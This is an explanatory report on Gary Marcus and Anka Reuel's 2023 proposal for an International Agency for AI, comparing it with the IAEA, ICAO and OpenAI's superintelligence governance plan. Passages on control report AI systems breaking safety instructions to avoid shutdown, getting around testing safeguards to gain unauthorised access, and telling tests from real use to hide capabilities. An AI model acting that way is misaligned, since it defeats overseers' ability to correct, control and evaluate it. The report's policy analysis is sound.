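# The 2023 Proposal for a Neutral, Nonprofit International Agency for AI

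## What did Marcus and Reuel propose in April 2023?

The International Agency for AI (IAAI) is a proposed global body that would develop rules for artificial intelligence and technical tools to control it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, proposed it on 18 April 2023 in a guest essay for The Economist, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. The essay, just over a thousand words long, describes the agency's purpose and gives some examples of its work, but includes almost nothing about how it would be set up.

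### The authors and the moment

Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University and the founder of Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought. By 2023 he was also a prominent critic of neural networks, the programs behind modern chatbots, which learn statistical patterns from large numbers of examples. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, a blog post from early May 2023, he described his disagreement with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who thinks that neural networks understand the world. Marcus added that he probably expected human-level AI later than Hinton did. He worried about unreliable systems in the hands of millions of people, whether or not AI became very clever, and wanted attention to near-term and long-term risks together. Reuel was a founding member of KIRA, a think-tank that promotes responsible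 AI.

Their essay came out five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Marcus and Reuel described ChatGPT as the fastest-growing consumer internet application ever. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also called for new regulators, outside audits, tracking of large computing facilities and public money for safety research. Within a week the letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, as Fortune (2023) reported. Marcus endorsed it, with some reservations about the details. His essay with Reuel is a separate proposal. It calls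 for an international body, which the letter does not, and it does not call for a pause.

Meanwhile, on 30 March, Italy's data-protection authority had ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the authority's grounds were that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data, that it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and that nothing kept children under 13 from using it. OpenAI then blocked Italian users. On 12 April the authority gave the company until 30 April to meet a list of conditions (Garante privacy, *ChatGPT*, 2023), so the service was still unavailable in Italy when the essay appeared.

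### The argument of the essay

Marcus and Reuel began by listing dangers of AI. Europol had warned of more cybercrime, and many experts feared a flood of misinformation before the 2024 American presidential election. Scientists had warned that people could use AI tools to design new toxins, and some people speculated about a long-term risk to humanity.

Marcus and Reuel argued that large language models, which write text by predicting the words likely to come next, are hard to trust because they are opaque. Even experts struggle to trace why a model gave a particular answer. The models also "hallucinate", or produce fluent but false statements. In the essay's example, ChatGPT falsely linked a law professor to sexual harassment, apparently because unrelated bits of text were statistically close. After an opinion piece tried to clear the matter up, Microsoft's Bing Chat made a similar error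 and attributed it to a USA Today article whose meaning it had reversed. Marcus and Reuel also warned of deliberate abuse, such as faked statements by election candidates or false medical advice. They noted that OpenAI itself had listed 12 serious concerns about GPT-4 and had no firm solution to any of them.

Marcus and Reuel complained that AI law was a patchwork. They counted 37 regulations mentioning AI in the previous year and found little co-ordination among the countries that had passed them. American states were writing different laws, and Britain proposed to divide oversight among several existing agencies. Marcus and Reuel thought this was bad for the public, because a patchwork has loopholes, and bad for companies, which would not want to build a separate model for each jurisdiction.

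The number 37 matches a count in the *2023 AI Index Report*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The institute searched the legislative records of 127 countries and found that the number of laws containing the words "artificial intelligence" had grown from 1 in 2016 to 37 in 2022. A law can contain the phrase and regulate very little. The 37 are laws, not countries, although Marcus spoke of "37 countries" in Fox News' *Do we need a UN for AI?*. Only 31 of the 127 countries had passed any such law since 2016, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence launches 2023 edition*.

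Italy is also a more complicated example because the authority there applied the GDPR, the data-protection regulation that covers the whole European Union. The case therefore shows uneven enforcement of a shared law more than a clash between national laws. Marcus and Reuel also did not mention the AI Act, the common AI law that the EU was then negotiating for its 27 members. They were right that nothing of the kind existed worldwide, but rules within Europe were already becoming less fragmented.

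Marcus and Reuel contrasted this disorder with what they saw as broad agreement. They wrote that people largely accept the same principles, such as safety, transparency, privacy and fairness, and that almost everyone thinks something must be done. They based the last claim on a poll published the day before.

Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues published the poll in *Preliminary Survey Results*, through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In January and February 2023 they asked 13,350 people in the United States and ten European countries how far they agreed that "Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a technology that requires careful management". People could agree or disagree, totally or partly, or say that they did not know. Across the sample, 91% agreed. In the United States, agreement had risen from 83% in 2018 to 91%, and the share who agreed "totally" from 52% to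 71%.

This is good evidence of growing public unease in rich Western countries, but poor evidence of support for an agency. The statement mentions no institution, so someone who wants companies to manage their own products carefully can agree with it as readily as someone who wants a world regulator. Dreksler and colleagues warned in a footnote that the question "invites consent", so they relied more on the rise in agreement over time than on its level. No one in the sample lived in Asia, Africa or Latin America, which further weakens the evidence of support for a global agency.

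### The agency in one sentence

Marcus and Reuel made their proposal in a single sentence, which called for the immediate development of a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI". Governments, large technology companies, non-profits, universities and society at large would give it guidance and "buy-in". The agency would work collaboratively to find governance and technical solutions to promote "safe, secure and peaceful AI technologies". Marcus and Reuel added that the time for such an agency had come, and cited a remark by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from two days earlier.

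Most of what follows in the essay is illustration, in the form of three problems that the agency might take on.

One problem the agency would work on is bias in hiring. People have long agreed that employers should not choose staff by gender, and there are ways to check older and simpler AI systems for this. Marcus and Reuel pointed to the interpretability provisions of the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, a White House document without legal force. Those checks don't work on chatbots. A manager can paste in a candidate's whole file and ask for a verdict, and no one can currently guarantee that the verdict is free of bias. Marcus and Reuel called this an "off-label" use, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose. The agency would develop a policy for such uses and build tools for auditing the systems from outside.

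Marcus and Reuel developed misinformation furthest as an example. On the policy side, the agency could ask how to penalise people who spread falsehoods on a large scale. On the technical side, it would start by measuring how much misinformation there is, how fast it is growing, and how much AI contributes to it. They wanted automated or partly automated tools for this, and noted that existing technology was better at producing misinformation than at detecting it. Their only explicit reason for an independent funder was that detection tools would benefit the public greatly, but companies might not earn enough from them to pay for the research.

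The remaining example was AutoGPT and BabyAGI, programs that had only just appeared and let amateurs chain AI systems together, so that one directs others towards a goal the user sets. Faults in such a chain are hard to find, and Marcus and Reuel said that the practice "may or may not prove to be safe". They quoted Marek Rosa, the head of the AI company GoodAI, who imagined billions of agents running on apps and servers and thought that the world might need something like antivirus software against them. Marcus and Reuel proposed that the agency have experts on call to give quick advice on this problem.

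In each of these cases, the agency would convene people, develop tools and give guidance. It would not inspect anyone's computers, license products or punish companies. It would study penalties for misinformation, but Marcus and Reuel did not say who would impose them.

### Two precedents

One of the historical models, though, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), has real powers. This treaty body in Vienna promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology. It also checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, using a system of declarations, accounting and inspections known as safeguards. Marcus and Reuel recalled that 81 countries had unanimously approved its statute, including its inspection rights. Their own definition closely follows the phrase they quoted for the IAEA's purpose, with "AI" in place of "nuclear".

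Marcus and Reuel's other precedent, which they called softer, was the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation. Its member states put those standards into their own law and enforce them themselves. The essay describes this as a model in which countries "make their own laws but take counsel from a global agency".

An agency modeled on the IAEA could send inspectors, while one modeled on ICAO would depend on what each state chose to do with its standards. The essay's three examples fit ICAO better, but its definition takes its language from the IAEA. Marcus and Reuel did not choose between the two, and wrote that finding the right model would take time, wisdom and collaboration. The IAEA also took time, as the vote on its statute came in 1956, eleven years after the end of the war that prompted the agency's creation.

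Marcus and Reuel closed with an appeal to act early. They said that designing the agency would be an enormous job, and that it would fail unless both governments and companies took part. The public around the world would need a place in it too. They warned that early decisions about privacy and anonymity on the internet had become locked in and, they suspected, had helped a culture of trolling to grow. They called a neutral non-profit "an important start".

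### The TED talk

Marcus made the same case in a talk within days of the essay. *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), which he describes as the essay's companion, puts more weight on the need for governance and research to be part of the same organisation. According to Video Highlight's *The Urgent Risks of Runaway AI*, a machine-made summary, Marcus argued that governance is needed because companies' incentives may not line up with what is good for society. He suggested that developers might have to make a safety case before they release a large language model widely, much as drug companies must run trials. Research was also needed, he argued, because the tools for managing the new risks did not yet exist.

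In the talk, Marcus also explained why he did not expect industry to fix the problem by building bigger versions of the same systems. He said that neural networks learn broadly but handle truth badly, while symbolic systems reason over explicit facts and rules but are hard to scale. He wanted to combine the two but admitted that he did not know how. On this view, a regulator without a research arm could demand trustworthy AI, but nobody would know how to supply it. Readers who expect ordinary progress to make chatbots reliable have less reason to accept this argument for a research arm, but they still have reason to support better auditing tools.

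In TED's description of the talk, Marcus calls for an organisation "to regulate the tech". That is stronger than anything in the essay, where the agency would work with the companies concerned to find solutions.

### Where CERN comes from

Accounts of the proposal often name the IAEA, ICAO and CERN as its models. The essay mentions only the first two, as does a news report from the time, The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*.

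CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, does research and has no regulatory role. Its member states jointly run and fund it. Marcus had called for a CERN for AI in 2017, and the idea came up again in a 2021 Carnegie Council podcast, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*. Marcus probably contributed to the mix-up. After testifying to the US Senate in May 2023, he wrote in a newsletter post that he had long pushed for "a CERN for AI and Global AI governance (which I emphasized in April...)", and named the TED talk and The Economist as the places where he had emphasized it. The April remark could refer to global governance alone or to both ideas.

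The essay proposes research on auditing tools and ways to measure misinformation, which would not require the agency to train its own frontier model. This is much smaller in scope than a "CERN for AI", which suggests a very large shared laboratory, perhaps one that builds advanced systems.

### What the authors left open

In their essay, Marcus and Reuel did not provide a statute, define "neutral", or say what kind of legal entity the agency would be. The IAEA and ICAO are intergovernmental organisations, created by states through treaties, with states as their members. A non-profit guided by companies and universities as well as governments could take a different form, such as a private foundation under one country's law.

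Marcus and Reuel expected support from governments, big business and society, but they gave no budget and did not say how the cost would be divided. In his blog post of early May, Marcus wrote that he had spent all his time since TED gathering collaborators and talking to leaders in government, business and science, and he appealed to philanthropists for help.

Marcus and Reuel also proposed no voting rule. They wanted the publics of the world to have "a seat at the table", but did not specify whether companies would vote alongside states, or whether China and the United States would have the same voting weight as Malta. They named no city or country as the agency's home. On enforcement, they left the choice between inspection and advice to whoever eventually designed the agency, and did not say what should happen if a government or company refused to co-operate.

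## Which harms was the agency meant to address?

Marcus and Reuel wrote much more about the harms they feared than about how the agency would run. Their essay names seven kinds of harm, which the table sorts by how each would come about and how far it had developed by April 2023. The last column gives the number of words, out of roughly 1,200 in the essay, that they wrote about each harm and what they wanted the agency to do about it.

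| Harm | How it comes about | State in April 2023 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, including about elections and medicine | People abuse the system | Experts feared a flood before the 2024 American election | about 180 |
| Unpredictable chains of AI agents | The system fails in ways that its builder cannot trace | Tools just released, safety unknown | about 130 |
| Biased hiring | The system fails at a task nobody tested it for | Possible with any chatbot | about 130 |
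| False accusations and other invented statements | The system fails | Had already happened | about 80 |
| Risk to humanity | Not explained | Long-term speculation | 16 |
| New toxins | People abuse the system | Scientists had warned of it | 15 |
| Cybercrime | People abuse the system | Europol had warned of it | 9 |

Misinformation, AI agents, biased hiring and false statements take up over 40% of the essay, while cybercrime, toxins and the risk to humanity get 40 words in total. Marcus and Reuel were most cautious about the most serious harm, writing that "others speculate" about a risk to humanity without saying who or how it might happen. They added that the agency's design had to account for both short-term and long-term risks, so catastrophic risk was within its remit, but none of their examples shows what the agency would do about it.

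These word counts fit what Marcus said elsewhere, though they are a crude guide to priorities because a newspaper essay naturally dwells on what readers can picture. In an interview with the news agency AFP, published as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown': AI sage Gary Marcus* (2023), he said he was not personally that concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not very concrete. He worried more generally that people were building AI systems without good control over them.

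The essay also cites a longer list of harms, the 12 concerns about GPT-4 that OpenAI had acknowledged in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and the company's safety work. They were invented statements, harmful content, unfair treatment of groups, disinformation, the spread of weapons, privacy, cybersecurity, risky emergent behaviour, interactions with other systems, economic effects, acceleration and overreliance. OpenAI described these as risks it had explored, and said its safeguards made the launch version much safer in most cases. Marcus and Reuel were fair to say that the company had no firm solutions, but they left out its partial ones.

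Marcus and Reuel's essay does not mention unemployment, copyright or the environmental impact of computing, all familiar complaints about AI. They wanted "peaceful" AI, but none of the harms they named involves armed forces.

### The pause letter and OpenAI's threshold

The pause letter, published a month earlier, also covers present and future harms, but it gives far more prominence to loss of control than the Economist essay does, and it does not mention biased decisions. The Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, and one day outnumber and replace humans, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Misinformation is the main overlap between the two texts. Some of the letter's remedies would help with present harms, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic content, legal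 liability for damage done by AI, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. But the pause covered only future models, so the chatbots that worried Marcus and Reuel would have stayed in use.

OpenAI proposed a much narrower remit about five weeks after the essay. Its post *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, concerns AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The three thought it conceivable that AI would surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and they thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems.

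Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and restrict how widely companies deployed them. They did not say where the threshold should be. They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of the rules, which individual countries could then impose.

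The authority would focus on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. It would leave other issues to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects could build models without such licences or audits. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and warned that applying similar standards to these systems would "water down the focus".

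An agency under OpenAI's plan would not have covered the false accusations, biased hiring and misinformation that Marcus and Reuel described, because existing chatbots could already cause them. It probably would not have covered AutoGPT either. Marcus and Reuel wanted better audits of these chatbots, while OpenAI wanted to exempt weaker models from compulsory audits. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that exemption, since it applied to the company's own products. But OpenAI was also inviting inspectors into its future work, which is more than Marcus and Reuel asked for in any of their examples.

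It is unclear how OpenAI's division of responsibility between the agency and individual countries would have worked for AI speech. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on "the bounds and defaults" for AI systems, but admitted they did not know how to design such a process. If those bounds include what an AI may say, individual countries would not decide that alone.

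### Control at every level of capability

In his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, Marcus had already objected to treating AI risk as a matter of very advanced systems. He did not expect machines that rapidly improve themselves any time soon. His immediate worry was what he called "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but has huge numbers of users and growing access to the outside world.

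Marcus reasoned that the damage someone can do depends more on power than on intelligence, and that power often comes from access. A fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. Similarly, an unreliable language model becomes more dangerous as people connect it to other software. His example was Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool.

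He also described how weak AI could contribute to a catastrophe. Terrorists might use language models alongside mass-produced propaganda, which could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate spread of pathogens. He said nobody knew how likely this was, but that the probability was not zero. If he is right, even an agency concerned only with mass casualties would have reason to examine models well below superintelligence.

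Marcus concluded that "the real issue is control". Geoffrey Hinton feared that people would lose control of self-improving machines. Marcus replied that people already had few controls over current AI, especially once they could link it to real-world software and to TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do odd jobs. He called language models a "dress rehearsal" for later systems that might be harder to control. He was still making this argument in December 2025. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he told a conference "you can't really align them", meaning that developers cannot make language models reliably do what people intend.

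But "control" can mean different things. A chatbot that invents an accusation is out of control in that its developer cannot prevent the error, whereas nobody could correct or switch off the machines that Hinton feared. A developer could greatly reduce invented facts, for instance by making a chatbot check a database, without learning anything about how to stop a system that resists correction.

AI agents make the connection more plausible, because they can fail by disobeying instructions. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 experts, found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some already violate them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In September 2026, 22 political leaders said that AI systems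 had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). This supports Marcus's view that control is a problem well before superintelligence, but it doesn't show that work on biased hiring would help to solve it.

Marcus applied the same argument to the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Shortly before it opened, he complained that it appeared to focus mainly on the long-term risk of machines beyond human control. He thought that worry was legitimate but wanted current risks on the agenda too. He still supported a CERN for AI safety and some form of global governance, "so long as we balance the portfolio of risks".

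He was partly right about the summit. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the declaration issued after it stressed risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, cybersecurity and problems of control. It also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Misuse and cyberattacks were near-term problems, so the declaration prioritised the most advanced AI more than the long term. Harms from ordinary systems, such as a biased verdict from a chatbot, were still a low priority.

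### Should the remit be broad or narrow?

The best argument for a broad remit is that many of the harms have the same source. Marcus and Reuel traced them to opaque, unreliable systems. A company trains one general model, and its customers then use it to sort job applications, answer medical questions and write code. The United Nations panel cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. A method for finding out why a model gave a certain answer could help both an auditor looking for bias and one looking for dangerous intentions. Separate agencies would each have to hire people with this expertise, which the panel says most countries lack.

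People are also already suffering from some of these harms. The panel reported that AI-generated child sexual abuse material was circulating more often online. It linked chatbots that reinforce whatever a user believes to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. An agency that waited for a system to cross OpenAI's threshold would not address these cases. If it started with them, it could build staff, methods and trust before it faced anything worse.

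Public opinion is weaker support. In early 2023, 91% of people polled said AI needed careful management, but they were not asked which harms they had in mind, so advocates of either remit can cite the result.

A better political argument is that a broad remit gives more governments a reason to join. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea warned that AI could deepen inequality, while President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil attacked the concentration of power in a few technology companies. An agency for existential risk would cover neither concern. Poorer countries, which have no frontier laboratories to inspect, might see little point in paying for such an agency.

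However, the members of an agency with a broad remit would have more to disagree about. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argues that AI raises such different problems in different fields that a single agency is unlikely to handle them well, and that a very broad one would struggle with the competing priorities and divergent political values of the UN's members. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several institutions with different functions will emerge instead of one. Such a system could cover many harms without any one body covering them all, but it might be a new form of the patchwork that Marcus and Reuel complained about.

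Values conflict most over misinformation, the harm Marcus and Reuel discussed at greatest length. Governments disagree about what is false, and some call true criticism misinformation. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a direct reply to the Economist essay, warns of a government that monitors how people use AI and punishes unapproved uses. Marcus and Reuel proposed no such monitoring. But they wanted the agency to study penalties for falsehoods and set no limits on those penalties, and a member government could use the agency's findings to justify censorship. OpenAI avoided this problem by leaving speech to individual countries.

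It is less clear that a narrow remit would be easier to agree on. The 22 leaders limited their call to frontier models. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when a system crosses a defined capability threshold. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The American and Chinese absences matter most, since companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the UN panel. At the General Assembly the next day, President Trump said that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. More than 30 leaders had backed the call by late October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). A narrow remit removes the dispute about speech, but a government that opposes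 any international control would still object.

A narrow remit's other supposed advantage is a clear test of which systems it covers, but OpenAI was still working on one three and a half years after its first post. UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI* reports that Altman and Brockman suggested basing the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They would compare models partly by "perplexity", which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A regulator can compute perplexity, but a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous, so the company also wanted other evaluations. A threshold based on monitoring would depend on whether developers can control their models, which brings OpenAI closer to Marcus's position.

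### What a 2026 inventory of risks adds

The International AI Safety Report is a useful check on both remits because it began with the Bletchley summit and its contributors include nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cover eight areas of risk: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and threats to human autonomy, such as people trusting AI without checking it.

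All of Marcus and Reuel's seven harms except biased hiring fit on this list. For example, false accusations come under unreliable systems and toxins under chemical weapons. The 2025 edition covered bias, along with privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, which looks at the wider effects. The Economist essay, in turn, has no counterpart to the sections on jobs and autonomy, although both were already concerns with chatbots in 2023. A broad remit based on the harms people can see at the time can still miss important ones.

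The remit OpenAI proposed covers much less of the list. Loss of control clearly belongs in it, and cyberattacks and weapons might if the model were powerful enough. Fraud, manipulation, everyday unreliability, lost jobs and dependence on chatbots would all be left to individual countries, even though Bengio and colleagues had already chosen a narrow focus. Their list suggests that "frontier" risk is quite different from existential risk and includes many present harms.

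The evidence also weakens the claim that existential risks would be easier to test for. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's effect on cybersecurity. For risks from future capabilities, they had to rely more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They judged, based on evidence published before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a true loss of control. But they found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a model could hide a capability that would put it above a threshold. Checking for hiring bias can be simpler, because an auditor can send a chatbot the same application many times under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the verdicts.

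International work on AI has started to divide between broad study and narrow enforcement. The UN panel reports on seven domains, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026), from economic effects to security and human rights, but its mandate does not let it prescribe policy. The leaders' call, which envisages verification, covers only frontier models. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* proposes combining breadth with power in a UN agency that would protect human rights as well as safety and help decide which AI products may go on sale.

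Marcus and Reuel's agency could cover many harms as long as it only advised governments and built tools, as it does in their examples, because governments can ignore advice they dislike. Before giving it inspection rights like the IAEA's, governments would have to agree on what counts as a violation for each harm, and agreement would be hardest to reach on misinformation.

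## How would it oversee AI companies and users?

Marcus and Reuel described the IAEA and ICAO in one sentence each, without explaining how either body checks compliance with its rules. Both work through governments, so an agency modelled on either would need governments to give it access to AI companies. It would have even less contact with the people who use chatbots.

### What 81 countries approved

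Marcus and Reuel's figure of 81 countries for the vote on the IAEA's statute matches the IAEA's *History* page, and the IAEA (2016) dated the vote to 23 October 1956 in an anniversary issue of its bulletin. *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, says 82 countries attended the conference and all were in favour. Approving a text commits a country to less than joining does. According to Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, 70 countries signed the statute on 26 October. It needed only 18 ratifications to take effect, which it did the following July.

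Marcus and Reuel's quotation is less accurate. They wrote that the statute's purpose was to "promote safe, secure and peaceful nuclear technologies", but that wording matches the History page, not the statute. Article II of the IAEA's statute requires the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military ends. The founding states put spreading the technology first and controlling it second. The later wording suits an agency for AI safety much better than the original.

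The statute did include inspection rights, as Marcus and Reuel wrote, but they covered only countries that had received nuclear material or other help through the agency, or that had agreed to inspections, for instance as part of a deal with a supplier. In those countries, inspectors would have "access at all times to all places and data" that they needed to account for the material. A country that built its own reactors without the agency's help had no duty under the statute to admit inspectors.

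That wider duty came later, from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Its Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* counts 12 such members that had still not concluded a full agreement by December 2018.

The treaty does not impose this duty on the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers, although they accept some inspections voluntarily. An AI treaty that followed this pattern would exempt the United States and China, which have the most AI development to inspect.

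### From a declaration to the Security Council

The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for the agreements that the NPT requires. Under such an agreement, the government does the initial accounting for all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, divided into zones called material balance areas. It measures what enters, leaves and is lost in each zone. It then sends the agency three kinds of report, described in the IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use*: one on changes in the stock, one listing the stock physically present, and one comparing the books with the physical stock.

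The agency's inspectors check these accounts with their own measurements and samples. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If inspectors find 104.7 kg, then 0.3 kg is "unaccounted for". If their instruments are accurate to within 0.5 kg, this gap is not evidence of theft, but a gap of 5 kg would be. The agency's formal conclusion for each zone is the amount unaccounted for, with its margin of error. Seals and cameras help inspectors notice if anyone moves material between visits.

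Governments keep some control over IAEA inspections. A state can object to an inspector, and the agency must then propose someone else, though repeated refusals go to its Board of Governors. Inspectors must protect industrial secrets, and a state can ask them to examine sensitive designs on its own premises so that the documents never leave. AI companies would probably want the same arrangement for their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

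If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board consists of member governments, and the ten most advanced in nuclear technology hold seats by right. It decides most questions by simple majority. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's help and ask for its material back, and a state that persistently breaks the rules can lose its membership rights. The agency cannot fine anyone or close a plant, and sanctions are a matter for the Security Council.

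The IAEA's Board can report a state without proof that it diverted nuclear material, if the agency can't verify that no diversion took place. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, where a company could otherwise gain by keeping auditors out. But the rule works because everyone knows what inspectors have to verify, and Marcus and Reuel's agency would first need to establish what to verify for each harm.

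Checking declared material also misses whatever a state has hidden. In a later brochure, the IAEA set itself the harder task of giving credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material or activities. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*, the agency has 178 member states but only about 350 inspectors.

### How ICAO gets governments to follow its standards

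ICAO oversees governments' rules. According to a legal text on EU Monitor, its Council, a group of member states, adopts standards and attaches them as annexes to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty.

Under Article 38 of the convention, a country must notify ICAO immediately if it does not fully comply with a standard, does not bring its own rules fully into line with it, or adopts rules that differ from it in some particular, according to ICAO's *Amendment To The Note On The Notification Of Differences* (2017). When ICAO amends a standard, a country that will not follow the change has 60 days to give notice. Article 38 does not require notice of differences from ICAO's recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*.

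A country's aviation authority compares its regulations with ICAO's text line by line and files any differences online, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company. The filing system is part of ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. ICAO's auditors examine whether a government has the laws, staff and procedures to supervise aviation safety, while the government itself inspects the airlines.

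Marcus and Reuel's description of ICAO as a source of counsel is fair but incomplete. A government may reject an ICAO standard, but it has a duty to disclose this, and other governments can take it into account when they decide whether to recognise its certificates for aircraft and crews. An airline that wants to fly abroad therefore has a reason to want good rules at home. Chatbots can be used abroad without such recognition, so an AI agency would have similar leverage only if countries agreed to restrict chatbots from places with weak rules.

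### What the proposal took and what it left behind

Marcus and Reuel took from the IAEA a statement of purpose and the precedent of inspection, and from ICAO the idea that countries keep writing their own laws. They left out most of the mechanisms described above. Their essay has no equivalent of the declarations that IAEA inspectors check, or of the notices of differences that make ICAO's standards more than advice. They also did not say who would judge evidence that a government or company disputed.

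Marcus and Reuel also left out the bargain behind the IAEA, in which countries gained access to the benefits of nuclear technology and in return accepted checks that they used it only for peaceful purposes. Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, describes this bargain in an extract from his book *We, the Robots?*, published by Cosmos, and proposes a similar one for AI. Countries such as the United States and China would share some of their technology, and recipients would promise not to build autonomous weapons and would guard against uncontrollable systems. Marcus and Reuel's agency would offer advice and auditing tools, which are useful but probably not enough to persuade a reluctant government to admit inspectors.

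Marcus was a little more specific in slides on the website of the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office, where he recommended that each country have its own AI agency alongside the international one. He called a voluntary international agency a good start but "maybe not enough in long run". He also wanted government-backed audits of AI systems already in use, and something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval process for systems that companies want to release widely. This arrangement is closer to ICAO than to the IAEA, since national agencies could approve the systems. After his Senate testimony, Marcus wrote that he and Sam Altman had both called for licensing and for safety reviews before release.

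### The safety case

In his TED talk, Marcus suggested a "safety case", which he compared to drug trials. He meant a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a product's benefits outweigh its risks. Engineers usually use the term more narrowly, for an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Either way, the developer has to show that the product is safe enough, rather than the regulator having to prove that it is dangerous. This seems sensible, since the developer knows most about its own model.

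A stated purpose is harder to define for a general chatbot, which will answer questions about almost anything, than for a medicine, which a drug company tests for a particular illness. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), a paper from the University of York, describes the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods as an open challenge for safety-critical uses. A developer could still make an honest safety case for a chatbot that drafts emails, but that case would be of very little use to a hospital or to a manager choosing whom to hire.

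The FDA, which Marcus used as a comparison, approves a drug for particular uses, but American doctors may lawfully prescribe it for others. A safety case on the FDA's model would therefore not stop the off-label uses of AI that worried Marcus and Reuel. Audits after release, which Marcus also called for, would address this better because auditors can look at what customers do with a system.

### A candidate's file in a chatbot

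Marcus and Reuel's example of a manager who asks a chatbot for a verdict on a candidate is a good test of both models, because the harm is ordinary and the misuse takes a few seconds. They did not work through what would happen next, so the table shows what each model would imply if designers copied it closely.

| | Agency like the IAEA | Agency like ICAO |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares what? | The government reports which chatbots companies offer and how they tested them | The government reports whether its law meets the agency's standard on AI in hiring |
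| Who tests the chatbot? | The developer, then the agency's inspectors | The developer or employer, as national law requires |
| Who judges the result? | A board of member governments | The national regulator |
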